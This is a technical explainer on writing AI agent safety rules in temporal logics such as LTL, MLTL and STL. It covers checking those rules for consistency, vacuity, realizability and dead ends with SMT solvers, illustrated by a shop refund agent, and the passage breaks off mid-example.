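# Automated consistency checking of temporal logic safety specifications for AI agents

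## Safety rules for an agent written as timed formulas

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, such as "every request gets an answer within three steps". An AI agent here is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions. Most recent agents use a large language model to pick the next call to a software tool, such as a payment service or a customer database. Developers can write an agent's safety rules in temporal logic and use a program to check whether any behaviour obeys all of them at once, which is called automated consistency checking. The check uses only the rules, so developers can run it before the agent does anything and can find rules that no agent, however capable, could follow together.

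The logics are much older than these agents. Amir Pnueli proposed Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) in 1977 as a way to verify computer programs, and engineers of physical systems later added deadlines and numbers. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced the variant that became Signal Temporal Logic (STL). Circuits were an early use. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković, gives the example of a signal that must always stay between −6 and 6. After each trigger, its absolute value must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL) comes from aerospace. *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)* (Li, Vardi and Rozier, 2022) describes it as a language for missions whose length engineers know in advance. A drone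 with half an hour of battery, for example, needs rules that cover half an hour. NASA's Lunar Gateway team chose MLTL for its requirements after a survey of verification tools, and *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also lists a robot on the International Space Station, several drones and a Japanese satellite among its uses.

Agent developers have adopted temporal logic because checking one action at a time misses much of what can go wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, surveyed 38 studies and found that 13 of them rest on temporal logic, more than on any other basis. One of their examples is the rule that authentication must precede data access, under which an otherwise legitimate read is a violation if it comes too early in the sequence. *Agents as Software* (2026) extends the point to whole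 runs, in which actions that are each valid can together exceed a budget. Whether an action is a violation can also depend only on elapsed time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a policy under which an agent may operate a device at most twice in any six hours, so the same command may be allowed or forbidden depending on how recently the earlier ones ran. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written policies, lets developers attach time windows to temporal operators for rules of this sort. Temporal logic is also convenient because an agent's run already comes as a finite, ordered list of events, which is close to the input these logics need.

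### Traces and basic conditions

A trace is a record of the values of all relevant variables at each time step, with the steps numbered from 0. The developer decides how long a step lasts. Li and colleagues treat steps as generic time units, which might be seconds or clock ticks, depending on the system.

Take a customer-service agent for a shop. Two propositions, meaning variables that are either true or false, are enough for a first rule. *Request* is true at a step when a customer asks for a refund, and *refund* is true when the agent pays one out. Here is the beginning of one possible trace:

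| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | – | true | – | – | – | true | true | – |
| refund | – | – | – | true | – | – | – | true |

A dash stands for false. In MLTL, all basic conditions are propositions like these two.

STL also allows numerical conditions, such as speed < 5. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) uses a discrete-time version in which a basic condition compares a linear function of the variables with a constant. So "the refunds paid today plus the refunds pending exceed 1000" is allowed, but a condition that multiplies two variables together is not. A trace whose values are real numbers is called a signal. To include true-or-false propositions, the developer adds a numerical variable for each one and reads the value 1 as "true".

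### Operators with time limits

Formulas combine basic conditions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and temporal operators that have an interval [a,b] of whole numbers. Let φ and ψ be any formulas, and let t be the step at which we evaluate a formula.

- **G[a,b] φ** ("always") is true at t if φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b. Example: G[0,10](speed < 5), "the speed stays below 5 from now through the next ten steps".
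- **F[a,b] φ** ("eventually") is true at t if φ is true at one or more of the steps from t+a to t+b. Example: F[0,3] refund, "a refund comes now or within the next three steps".
- **φ U[a,b] ψ** ("until") is true at t if ψ is true at some step t′ between t+a and t+b, and φ is true in the meantime. Example: hold U[0,5] approved, "the payment stays on hold until someone approves it, which happens within five steps". The logics disagree about what "in the meantime" covers, a matter taken up below.

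A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The intervals inside a formula, though, count from whichever step is under consideration. That is what makes nested operators useful, and it is also what makes them hard to read. The first rule for the refund agent is

G[0,20](request → F[0,3] refund).

In English, the formula means that at every step from 0 to 20, if a customer asks for a refund, the agent pays one within three steps. Testing a trace against it means checking each step from 0 to 20. At a step without a request, the "if … then" is automatically true. The table has a request at step 5, so F[0,3] refund must be true at step 5, which means the agent must pay a refund at step 5, 6, 7 or 8. The refund at step 7 meets that condition. It also meets the condition for the request at step 6, and the refund at step 3 meets the condition for the request at step 1. If there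 are no later requests, the trace satisfies the rule.

In some respects, the formula requires less than the English sentence suggests. One refund at step 7 satisfied two requests because *refund* is a proposition with no link to a particular customer. An unrequested refund does not violate the rule. A request at step 21 creates no obligation because the outer interval has ended, and a trace without any requests satisfies the rule trivially. A developer who wants a stricter rule has to write a different formula, perhaps with more variables.

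### Three logics and the two meanings of "until"

The three logics share these operators and differ in what surrounds them.

| Logic | Basic conditions | Time limits | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | true-or-false propositions | none | usually infinite |
| MLTL | true-or-false propositions | a finite interval on every temporal operator | finite |
| STL, in discrete time with bounded operators | numerical comparisons, and propositions coded as numbers | a finite interval on every temporal operator | signals over steps 0, 1, 2 and so on |

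LTL has no time limits, so the formula G(request → F refund), without intervals, means that every request is eventually followed by a refund. No finite log can violate it, because a missing refund might still come later. With the intervals in place, a log with a request at step 5 and no refund by step 8 violates the formula. LTL also has an operator for "at the next step", which MLTL doesn't need because the interval [1,1] serves the same purpose.

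Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, built on a bounded subset of an older timed logic. Their later overview defines STL over continuous time and permits intervals without an upper end. Melani and colleagues restrict it to discrete time and bounded operators to make the automatic check feasible. They argue that this loses little in practice, because digital hardware samples the world in steps and a flight or drone mission has an end. The restriction to discrete time is easy to accept for software agents, since tool calls are discrete events, but bounded operators may not suit agents that are supposed to run indefinitely.

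*STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) describes MLTL as the part of discrete-time STL that uses only propositions, except that the two logics define "until" differently. For φ U[a,b] ψ to hold at the present step t, both require ψ to be true at some step t′ from t+a to t+b. STL also requires φ to be true at every step from t through t′, whereas MLTL requires this only from t+a through the step before t′.

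Suppose the rule is hold U[2,5] approved, the payment request arrives at step 0, and the only approval comes at step 4. Two more variants of "until" come from older definitions, one in Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), the timed extension of LTL from which MLTL descends, and the other in STL over continuous time, as defined in Maler and Ničković's overview.

| Definition of "until" | When the hold must be in force |
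|---|---|
| Discrete-time STL | steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| MLTL | steps 2 and 3 |
| MTL over whole-number time | steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Continuous-time STL | every moment strictly between 0 and 4 |

An agent that puts the payment on hold only at step 2 therefore obeys the rule in MLTL and breaks it in STL. The same is true of an agent that places the hold immediately but lifts it in the same step as the approval arrives. Li and colleagues consider the MLTL version more user-friendly for people who write specifications. That is debatable for a rule like this one, because most English speakers would expect "on hold until approved" to mean that the hold starts immediately.

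Neither version can express anything that the other cannot. Zamponi and colleagues give translations in both directions. To state the STL version of φ U[a,b] ψ in MLTL, one writes

G[0,a] φ ∧ (φ U[a,b] (φ ∧ ψ)).

The first part covers the steps from now to the start of the interval, and the extra φ on the right covers the final step. To state the MLTL version in STL, one writes

F[a,a]((φ ∨ ψ) U[0,b−a] ψ).

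Here F[a,a] moves the starting point forward by a steps, and φ ∨ ψ removes the requirement that φ still hold when ψ becomes true. The translations are simple, but someone has to remember to apply them when moving a rule from one tool to another. Rules that use only G and F, like the refund rule, don't need translating.

### The horizon

Kosaian and colleagues use a definition for finite traces that makes G[5,10] φ automatically true on a trace that ends before step 5, and F[5,10] φ automatically false. A trace that stops at step 4 thus satisfies both G[5,10] refund and G[5,10] ¬refund, although no agent that keeps running could obey both. The result on a short trace can also be provisional. For example, F[0,2] refund is false on a two-step trace with no refund, but becomes true if a third step with a refund follows.

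The remedy is to know how much of a trace a formula can depend on. The horizon is the last time step that can affect whether a bounded formula is true, counted from the step at which we evaluate it. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A basic condition has horizon 0.
- ¬φ has the same horizon as φ.
- φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ and φ → ψ have the larger of the two horizons.
- G[a,b] φ and F[a,b] φ have horizon b plus the horizon of φ.
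- φ U[a,b] ψ has horizon b plus the larger of the two horizons. With the MLTL "until" one may first subtract 1 from the horizon of φ, because φ need not hold at the final step.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, gives this definition for every operator except "until". Kosaian and colleagues include "until" in their definition of computation length, a closely related quantity that counts the steps the formula needs and is therefore one higher than the horizon. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) adds the upper bounds along each chain of nested operators and takes the largest sum, which is a quick way to find the horizon by hand.

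In the refund rule, *request* and *refund* each have horizon 0, so F[0,3] refund has horizon 3 + 0 = 3. The implication's horizon is the larger of 0 and 3, which is 3. The whole formula, G[0,20](request → F[0,3] refund), therefore has horizon 20 + 3 = 23. The rule covers requests up to step 20, and the refund for a request at step 20 can come as late as step 23.

Deeper nesting pushes the horizon out quickly. Zamponi and colleagues have an example from crop irrigation, in which f is the flow of water in litres per minute:

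G[0,120](f ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30](f < 5)).

Whenever the flow reaches 50, it must fall below 5 within ten steps and stay there for another thirty. The horizon is 120 + 10 + 30 = 160, although no single interval in the formula goes beyond 120.

With a finite horizon, the search for a permitted behaviour is finite, at least when all variables are true or false. For the refund rule, only steps 0 to 23 matter. Two propositions allow four combinations at each of these 24 steps, which gives 4^24, or about 281 trillion, different traces. Checking them one by one is impractical, and a single real-valued variable makes the number of signals infinite.

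Many methods for avoiding that enumeration rely on an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether logical constraints over numbers and other data can all be true at once. The solver most used in this field is Microsoft Research's *Z3*. Given x > 3 and x + y < 5, it can return values such as x = 4 and y = 0. If the constraints contradict each other, it can prove that no such values exist.

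Some agent systems already use such solvers while the agent is running. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that turns each decision about an agent's next action into one SMT query over the events so far. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a solver as the language model generates its tool calls.

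## What it means for a set of rules to be consistent

A set of rules is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them together. Checking consistency means joining the rules with ∧ and testing whether the resulting formula is satisfiable. Consistency is a low standard, because the trace can be odd and the agent doesn't have to be able to bring it about.

Contradictions can still be hard to see. Zamponi and colleagues give the irrigation controller two rules besides the one from the previous section, under which a flow of 50 must drop below 5 within ten steps and stay there for another thirty. A watering rule, G[0,100] F[10,40](f ≥ 50), requires at each step from 0 to 100 that the flow reach 50 some 10 to 40 steps later. A flood rule, G[0,120](f < 100), caps the flow. Each rule is reasonable, but no signal satisfies all three. Once the flow reaches 50, a dry spell of 31 consecutive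 steps below 5 has to follow. The watering rule prevents this because it requires a flow of at least 50 somewhere in every stretch of 31 consecutive steps between steps 10 and 140. Widening its interval by one step, to [10,41], makes the set consistent. A signal that repeats one step at 60 litres per minute followed by 31 dry steps then satisfies all three rules. The STLSAT tool finds the original contradiction in under a second and shows that it doesn't involve the flood rule.

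### Other questions with the same answer

A program that decides satisfiability can answer several other questions about rules, because a formula is true of every trace exactly when its negation is true of no trace.

- A rule φ is a tautology, meaning that every trace satisfies it, if ¬φ is unsatisfiable.
- φ implies ψ if φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.
- φ and ψ are equivalent if each implies the other, which takes two queries.
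- A rule is redundant in a set if the remaining rules imply it, so that the remaining rules together with its negation are unsatisfiable.

The refund agent from the previous section has the rule G[0,20](request → F[0,3] refund), called the deadline rule from here on. Suppose a colleague later adds G[0,20](request → F[0,5] refund). The new rule is redundant, because a trace that obeyed the deadline rule but broke the new one would need a refund within three steps of some request and none within five, which is impossible. Redundant rules do not change what the agent may do, but they are worth finding because the colleague may have meant something else. It makes sense to check consistency before redundancy, because a contradictory set implies every formula, so any rule added to it counts as redundant.

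### A clash that appears only when a customer asks

Now suppose the fraud department wants time to look at each request and adds a waiting rule, "after a request, no refund for the next 4 steps":

G[0,20](request → G[0,4] ¬refund).

If a customer asks for a refund at step 5, the deadline rule requires a refund at step 5, 6, 7 or 8, but the waiting rule forbids one from step 5 to step 9. The rules conflict in the same way for a request at any other step from 0 to 20. A consistency checker will still correctly report that the two rules are consistent. Its witness might be a trace in which nobody ever asks for a refund, which satisfies both rules trivially.

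This is vacuous satisfaction. *Property Specification Patterns at Work* (Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues) describes it as satisfying a specification in some uninteresting way. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives a more exact test. A trace satisfies a formula vacuously if one could replace some part of the formula with anything and the trace would still satisfy it. For example, the trace without requests would still satisfy the deadline rule if one replaced "refund" with "delete the customer database".

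The remedy is to require the trigger to occur. With F[0,20] request added, the solver must look for a trace with at least one request in the relevant period. No such trace satisfies both rules, so the conflict now shows up as an ordinary contradiction.

For nested rules, the developer has to work out when a trigger matters. Dokhanchi and colleagues call this period the effective interval and compute it by adding up the bounds of the operators around the trigger. In

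G[1,2](F[3,5] b → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d)),

the trigger c sits inside G[4,6], which sits inside G[1,2]. It therefore matters from step 1 + 4 = 5 to step 2 + 6 = 8, and the condition to add is F[5,8] c. A request for c at step 12 would prove nothing about this rule.

The added conditions are part of the check, not part of the agent's rules. Adding them one at a time before trying combinations is safer. For example, if one rule applies only when the shop is open all day and another only when it is closed all day, requiring both triggers in the same trace produces a contradiction that is not evidence of a flaw in the rules.

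### Debugging rules without running the system

Dokhanchi and colleagues built these ideas into an automatic debugger for STL requirements, which Zamponi and colleagues credit as the first work on the problem. The debugger runs three checks in order and returns a formula to its writer at the first failure. The first is a validity check, which finds formulas that no trace satisfies or that every trace satisfies, and the second checks for redundancy. The third looks for vacuity in the rules themselves, regardless of the system they apply to. It replaces one occurrence of a basic condition with "false", and if the original set of rules implies the altered rule, the condition contributes nothing there.

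The deadline and waiting rules fail this last check. Replacing "refund" with "false" in the deadline rule leaves G[0,20] ¬request, "nobody asks for a refund", which the two rules together imply. To prove this, the debugger must show that the two rules are unsatisfiable together with the negation, F[0,20] request. This is the same query as in the remedy above, but with the debugger nobody has to think of the trigger.

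To see how common such errors are, Dokhanchi and colleagues ran the debugger on formulas from a study of VISPEC, a graphical tool for writing requirements. In the study, thirty people turned English sentences about cars into formulas. Twenty were from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten were from industry and had worked with them. Of the 87 formulas that went through the debugger, 5 failed the validity check, 9 contained a redundant part and 5 were vacuous. So 22 per cent had a fault that a program could find without any information about cars. The other 68 could still be wrong, since a formula with the wrong speed limit can pass all three checks.

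People who know temporal logic make these mistakes too. In a separate survey, one such person had to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. The answer was

F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20](speed > 100)).

Every car satisfies this formula, even a parked one. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if … then" is true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy "eventually". If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the formula is true at time 0. Replacing → with ∧ fixes the formula.

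The debugger needed seven seconds to recognise a formula of this form as a tautology, and between 14 seconds and about two minutes for three redundant ones. One vacuous formula took 39,645 seconds, or eleven hours. Much of this time was due to the debugger's method, which translates STL into Metric Interval Temporal Logic, a related logic with continuous time and true-or-false propositions, and passes the result to an existing solver. The translation also has to preserve relationships between numbers. A speed above 100 is always above 80, but if "above 100" and "above 80" become unrelated propositions, that fact is lost and some vacuous formulas look sound. The translation therefore splits such conditions into non-overlapping bands, and the number of bands can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

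Vacuity also distorts tests of a finished system. Dokhanchi and colleagues simulated a car's automatic transmission against four requirements and counted the runs in which a requirement's trigger never occurred. One requirement forbade a change from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs the car never changed from second to first, so those runs gave no evidence that the requirement held. The counts for the other three requirements were 1,994 of 2,000, 1,996 of 2,000, and 97 of 307. One of the four formulas also has an implication inside "eventually" where the English sentence has "and", much like the survey answer above. It would be sensible to run the same count on an agent's logs before treating a clean record as reassurance.

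### When the agent does not control the trigger

Suppose the fraud department gives way and shortens the waiting period:

G[0,20](request → G[0,2] ¬refund).

The deadline rule and the shortened waiting rule pass every check described so far. Even with F[0,20] request added, a trace in which a customer asks at step 5 and the agent pays at step 8 satisfies them. But neither rule ties a refund to a particular customer, so if a second customer asks at step 6, the waiting rule forbids all refunds from step 6 to step 8. The deadline for the first request expires at step 8, so the agent must break one of the rules.

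The satisfiability check misses this because the solver chooses the whole trace, including what the customers do, but real customers choose for themselves. A stricter notion, realizability, accounts for this. The developer divides the variables into those the agent controls, such as *refund*, and those its environment controls, such as *request*. According to Narizzano and colleagues, a set of rules is satisfiable if some closed system obeys it, and realizable if some open system, which receives input from outside, obeys it.

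Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, define a strategy as a function that takes everything the environment has done up to and including the present step and returns the agent's action for that step. They call a set of rules realizable if some strategy produces a trace that satisfies all the rules for every possible sequence of environment actions. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications*, present this as a game in which a controller tries to satisfy the specification and an environment tries to violate it. The environment moves first at each step, so the agent can pay a refund in the same step as the request, but the agent cannot see what the environment will do in later steps.

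Some rules are unrealizable only because they need foresight. Consider "refund now exactly when the customer will complain at the next step":

G[0,20](refund ↔ F[1,1] complaint),

where ↔ means "exactly when". Many traces satisfy it, including ones with plenty of refunds and complaints, so neither a consistency check nor a vacuity check finds anything wrong. No strategy satisfies it. If the agent pays a refund at step 4, the customer can stay silent at step 5, and if the agent doesn't pay, the customer can complain. Arteche and Hermo use an example of the same form and contrast it with one in which the order is reversed. "Refund exactly one step after each complaint" is realizable, because the agent only has to remember the last step.

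It is easy to write milder versions of the foresight rule by accident. The payment rule from the previous section, hold U[0,5] approved, requires an approval within five steps. If a human manager does the approving, the rule is unrealizable, because the manager may not answer in time. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) has a similar case, in which a program must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything while an outside signal is off. It describes two kinds of repair, weakening the rule and adding an assumption about the environment. For the payment rule, the developer could let the hold continue for as long as there is no approval, or could assume that the manager always answers within five steps. With that assumption, the guarantee holds only if the manager does answer in time.

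A realizability check also detects the original conflict between the deadline rule and the four-step waiting rule, even without the condition F[0,20] request. If the developer listed that condition among the agent's rules, the rules would be unrealizable even if they didn't conflict, because no agent can make a customer ask for a refund.

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 requirements from a hazard analysis for a robot that helps people dress. They wrote them as 117 distinct formal requirements in FRET, NASA's tool for turning structured English into temporal logic, and then used FRET's realizability check to look for inconsistencies and gaps. One requirement is that the robot stop immediately when it loses track of the user. The robot does not control whether it loses track of the user, so a check that let the solver keep the user always in view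 would be of little use.

Realizability is harder to check than satisfiability. A satisfiability check determines whether some choice of values for all the variables at all the steps satisfies the rules. A realizability check must determine whether, for every request at step 0, there is a response such that, for every request at step 1, there is again a response, and so on to the horizon. Arteche and Hermo note that for full LTL, realizability can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, whereas satisfiability needs only polynomial memory. They show that polynomial memory is also enough for realizability when every bounded operator has been written out step by step, so that F[0,3] refund becomes "refund now, or in one step, or in two, or in three".

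Writing the operators out can itself take a lot of computation, because a four-digit time limit, as in F[0,3600], expands into 3,601 cases. Cimatti and colleagues avoid the expansion by translating bounded formulas into statements about the past, for which they can build a compact monitor. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (2023) proposes another method and reports that it outperforms earlier tools on benchmarks with large time limits.

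Numerical variables also make consistency harder to check, because the environment may then have infinitely many moves at each step, as *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) points out. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports that no algorithm can settle every case with infinite domains, although the solver Z3 solved most of the models tested in that paper. This limit applies to runs of unlimited length. If the horizon is finite and the conditions are linear, the chain of alternating choices is finite and the question is decidable in principle.

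### Dead ends

A realizable set of rules can still trap an agent. Replace the customer's request with a promise that the agent itself makes:

G[0,20](promise → F[0,3] refund)
G[0,20](promise → G[0,4] ¬refund).

These rules are realizable because the agent can satisfy them by never promising anything. But making a promise doesn't immediately break a rule, so a monitor that blocks only rule-breaking actions would allow it. An agent that chooses one action at a time could therefore make the promise and have no permitted action left three steps later.

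Real-time consistency, or rt-consistency, rules out such dead ends. A set of rules has this property if every finite trace that has not yet broken any rule can continue forever without breaking one. For bounded rules it is enough to continue to the horizon. Amalinda Post, Jochen Hoenicke and Andreas Podelski introduced the notion in 2011, and Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, give an example with two rules for a machine:

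- After a request, the machine responds 3 to 4 time units later.
- After a repair signal, the machine goes off 5 time units later and gives no response for 3 time units.

Both triggers can occur without a violation if they are far enough apart, so requiring both in a trace does not reveal a conflict. But if a request arrives 3 time units after the repair signal, the response is due 6 or 7 time units after the signal, when the machine is off. No rule has been broken when the request arrives, but a violation is already unavoidable.

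Jéron and colleagues repair the set by adding a third rule, under which no request may arrive for 5 time units after a repair signal. A badly timed request now breaks a rule as soon as it arrives, which removes the dead end and makes the set rt-consistent. Whether this helps the machine depends on who sends the requests. If customers send them, the third rule is an assumption about other people's behaviour, and rt-consistency does not distinguish such assumptions from constraints on the machine. The same limitation applies to the foresight rule. It is rt-consistent because any finite trace that obeys it can continue if the customer complains at the right moments, but no agent can follow it. Neither property implies the other, so a developer who worries about both hostile inputs and short-sighted agents needs both checks.

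Checking rt-consistency exactly means exploring the combined states of all the rules. Jéron and colleagues tested this on a factory model in which a carriage and a mechanical arm pass objects to a conveyor belt. Sets of 15 to 18 requirements took one or two seconds, 26 requirements took 64 seconds and 28 took 694. With 29, the check reached its three-hour limit. Plain satisfiability checking can handle much larger sets. Narizzano and colleagues checked up to 1,920 artificially generated LTL requirements in less than 500 seconds of processor time, though these requirements are not directly comparable to those for the factory model.

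Partial consistency saves time by checking rules in pairs. It considers moments when both rules are one step away from a possible violation. If some run through such a moment obeys the first rule and some run through it obeys the second, the test requires a run that obeys both. A pair that fails is rt-inconsistent, but the full set may not be. For example, the request and repair rules fail as a pair but pass once the third rule is present.

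The incremental methods of Jéron and colleagues deal with these false alarms. They start from a pair of rules and look for a trace that leads to a dead end. If that trace breaks none of the other rules, the conflict is real and the search stops. If it breaks one, the program adds that rule to the batch and searches again. The two incremental methods that use bounded search took 138 and 232 seconds on the set of 29 requirements that the exact check could not handle, but they cannot prove a set rt-consistent. On one set of 18 requirements, the partial consistency method found no conflict, while the other two methods each found one. The exact check was faster on small sets.

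Whether a consistency check can acceptably miss conflicts depends on when it is run. In *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, a thesis on traffic rules for automated vehicles, Becker (2025) argues that during development, avoiding false warnings matters more than proving the consistency of a specification that may still be incomplete. Becker's ideal notions of consistency appear to be undecidable for such rules, so the thesis uses weaker ones, under which every reported violation also violates the ideal. Avoiding false warnings is a good policy for a draft, but for an agent about to handle real payments, a missed dead end is probably worse than an unnecessary review.

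The table sets out the notions for the refund agent. "Query" means one satisfiability check.

| Notion | What it catches | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | rules that no trace satisfies together | the deadline and four-step waiting rules, once F[0,20] request is added | one query |
| Redundancy | a rule that the others already imply | "refund within five steps" beside "refund within three" | one query per rule |
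| Vacuity | conditions that have no effect, and rules that can hold only if a trigger never occurs | the deadline and four-step waiting rules as they stand | one query per basic condition; seconds to eleven hours per formula for Dokhanchi and colleagues |
| Realizability | conflicts that the environment can force, and rules that need foresight | the shortened waiting rule; "refund exactly when the customer will complain" | alternating choices at every step; doubly exponential time for full LTL |
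| Real-time consistency | dead ends that the agent can reach without breaking a rule | the two promise rules | 694 seconds for 28 requirements and over three hours for 29 for Jéron and colleagues |
| Partial and incremental versions | some of those dead ends | the two promise rules | 138 to 232 seconds for the same 29 requirements, without proof that no dead end remains |

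## Turning the check into constraints for a solver, and how hard it is

The input language of an SMT solver has no "always" or "eventually", so a checker must first translate the temporal rules. It can write out every time step up to the horizon, or it can treat time as an integer and keep the intervals as they are. It can also translate MLTL rules into LTL, which has had its own solvers for much longer.

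### One copy of each variable per time step

The quantifier-free encoding gives every variable a separate copy for each step from 0 to the horizon. The result has no "for all" or "there exists" in it, hence the name. If a is an angle, a₂ is the angle at step 2. The program then removes the temporal operators, starting from the outside:

- A basic condition at step t uses the copies for step t, so a ≥ 80 becomes aₜ ≥ 80.
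- ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stay as they are.
- G[m,n] φ at step t becomes "φ at step t+m **and** φ at step t+m+1 **and** …", up to step t+n.
- F[m,n] φ at step t becomes the same list joined by **or**.
- φ U[m,n] ψ becomes a list of options joined by **or**, one for each step at which ψ could be true. Each option also requires φ at all the steps that the logic's definition of "until" demands.

Melani and colleagues illustrate this with G[2,3] F[0,1](a ≥ 80), which requires at steps 2 and 3 that the angle be at least 80 either immediately or one step later. Removing G leaves

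F[0,1](a ≥ 80) at step 2 ∧ F[0,1](a ≥ 80) at step 3,

and removing F then gives

(a₂ ≥ 80 ∨ a₃ ≥ 80) ∧ (a₃ ≥ 80 ∨ a₄ ≥ 80).

The solver can satisfy both brackets by setting a₃ to 80. The angles it assigns, read in order, form a witness, such as an angle of 0 at every step except step 3, where it is 80.

The refund agent's conflict looks like this after translation. For a request at step 5, the deadline rule and the four-step waiting rule become

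request₅ → (refund₅ ∨ refund₆ ∨ refund₇ ∨ refund₈)
request₅ → (¬refund₅ ∧ ¬refund₆ ∧ ¬refund₇ ∧ ¬refund₈ ∧ ¬refund₉).

Both can be true only if request₅ is false. The same reasoning shows that request₀ to request₂₀ must all be false, but the added condition F[0,20] request translates to request₀ ∨ … ∨ request₂₀, which requires at least one of them to be true. The solver can derive this contradiction from these few dozen statements without checking the quadrillion or so possible traces.

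If each rule has a label, the solver can also report which rules conflict by returning the labels of an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the rules that is contradictory by itself. Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues built a tool around this idea in *Automated SMT-based Consistency Checking of Industrial Critical Requirements* and applied it to the fuel display in Scania's heavy vehicles. Each requirement keeps one identifier from the English sentence to the solver's input, so engineers can trace a core back to the original wording. They describe the cores as minimal, although Z3 does not guarantee this by default. Zamponi and colleagues have so far built core extraction only into STLSAT's tableau, so the tool's encodings do not return cores.

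### How the constraints grow

The number of copies of each variable grows with the horizon, which is Melani and colleagues' main objection to this encoding. One of their test sets has 37 requirements for a satellite's attitude control and a horizon of 13,799 steps, so each variable needs up to 13,800 copies.

Nesting operators multiplies the size of the expanded formula. For example, G[0,1000] F[0,1000] p means that at every step from 0 to 1000, p is true at that step or within the next 1000. Removing G produces 1,001 copies of the inner formula, and removing F turns each copy into a list of 1,001 alternatives. The result has 1001 × 1001 = 1,002,001 literals (basic conditions or their negations). Adding a third operator, as in G[0,1000] F[0,1000] G[0,1000] p, increases the total to more than a billion.

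Most of these literals are repeats. The formula with a million literals contains only 2,001 different ones, p₀ to p₂₀₀₀, because the windows overlap. A program can avoid the repetition by defining a new true-or-false variable for each subformula at each step and reusing it wherever that subformula appears. This reduces the billion literals to about three million.

The program can reduce the number of literals further by reusing definitions across overlapping windows. It can define "p occurs in the two steps from t", use that to define "p occurs in the four steps from t", and keep doubling up to 512 steps. Two overlapping windows of 512 steps cover any window of 1,001, so G[0,1000] F[0,1000] p needs only about 50,000 literals. The program still needs a separate copy of p for each time step, however many definitions it shares.

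### Time as a variable

The first-order encoding avoids the copies. In the version by Li and colleagues, each proposition becomes a function from whole numbers to true or false, so refund(7) means "the agent pays a refund at step 7". The operators become quantifiers with limits. The deadline rule, for example, turns into

for all i from 0 to 20: request(i) → there exists j from i to i+3 such that refund(j).

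"Until" needs an existential quantifier for the step at which ψ is true and a universal quantifier for the relevant steps before it, at which φ must hold. MLTL traces are finite, so the full encoding also includes a variable for the trace length, which the solver must choose.

The length of the translated formula hardly depends on the time limits. Li and colleagues give the example G[0,10000] p ∧ F[0,10001] ¬p, which holds only if p is true from step 0 through step 10,000 and false at step 10,001. Its first-order translation consists of two short quantified statements, whereas writing out every step would take 20,003 literals.

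Zamponi and colleagues extended the encoding to STL by letting functions return real numbers as well. They also translate G and F directly, because treating F[m,n] φ as "true until φ" would add an unnecessary "for all" to every F. Their encoding did better than the original on a set of avionics formulas that use only G and F, which they attribute to its having fewer quantifiers.

The drawback is that solvers have difficulty with quantifiers. Given enough time and memory, a solver can decide any quantifier-free problem with linear conditions. No program can do the same for every statement that combines quantifiers over whole numbers with unknown functions, so solvers rely partly on heuristics to choose which values to try. As Filipovikj and colleagues point out, Z3 may return "unknown". Bounded rules always have a definite answer, because one could write out every step, but the solver may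 not find it. A developer should treat "unknown" as a failed check, not as weak evidence that the rules are consistent.

Even so, Li and colleagues kept the quantifiers. In their preliminary tests, formulas without quantifiers became too large to read as the bounds grew and also seemed to perform worse. The researchers conjecture that optimisations inside the solver explain the difference in performance.

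Neither encoding was clearly better in later tests. On the satellite requirements, whose contradictions come from operators that are not nested, STLSAT's first-order encoding succeeded and its quantifier-free encoding ran out of time. The opposite happened on the irrigation rules, which have a horizon of only 160, and on a set of aerospace requirements with a horizon of 1,010. The first-order encoding seems to suit requirements with long time limits and little nesting, while the quantifier-free encoding, which writes out the steps, is a sensible choice when the horizon is short. STLSAT can run both at the same time, so users do not have to choose one in advance.

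### Translating MLTL into older logics

Li and colleagues also tried to reuse existing solvers for LTL. The link is LTL's operator X, "at the next step", which lets a program peel off a time limit one step at a time:

- If the interval starts later than 0, φ U[a,b] ψ becomes X(φ U[a−1,b−1] ψ).
- If it starts at 0 and ends later, φ U[0,b] ψ becomes ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U[0,b−1] ψ)).
- φ U[0,0] ψ becomes ψ.

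For F[0,3] refund this gives
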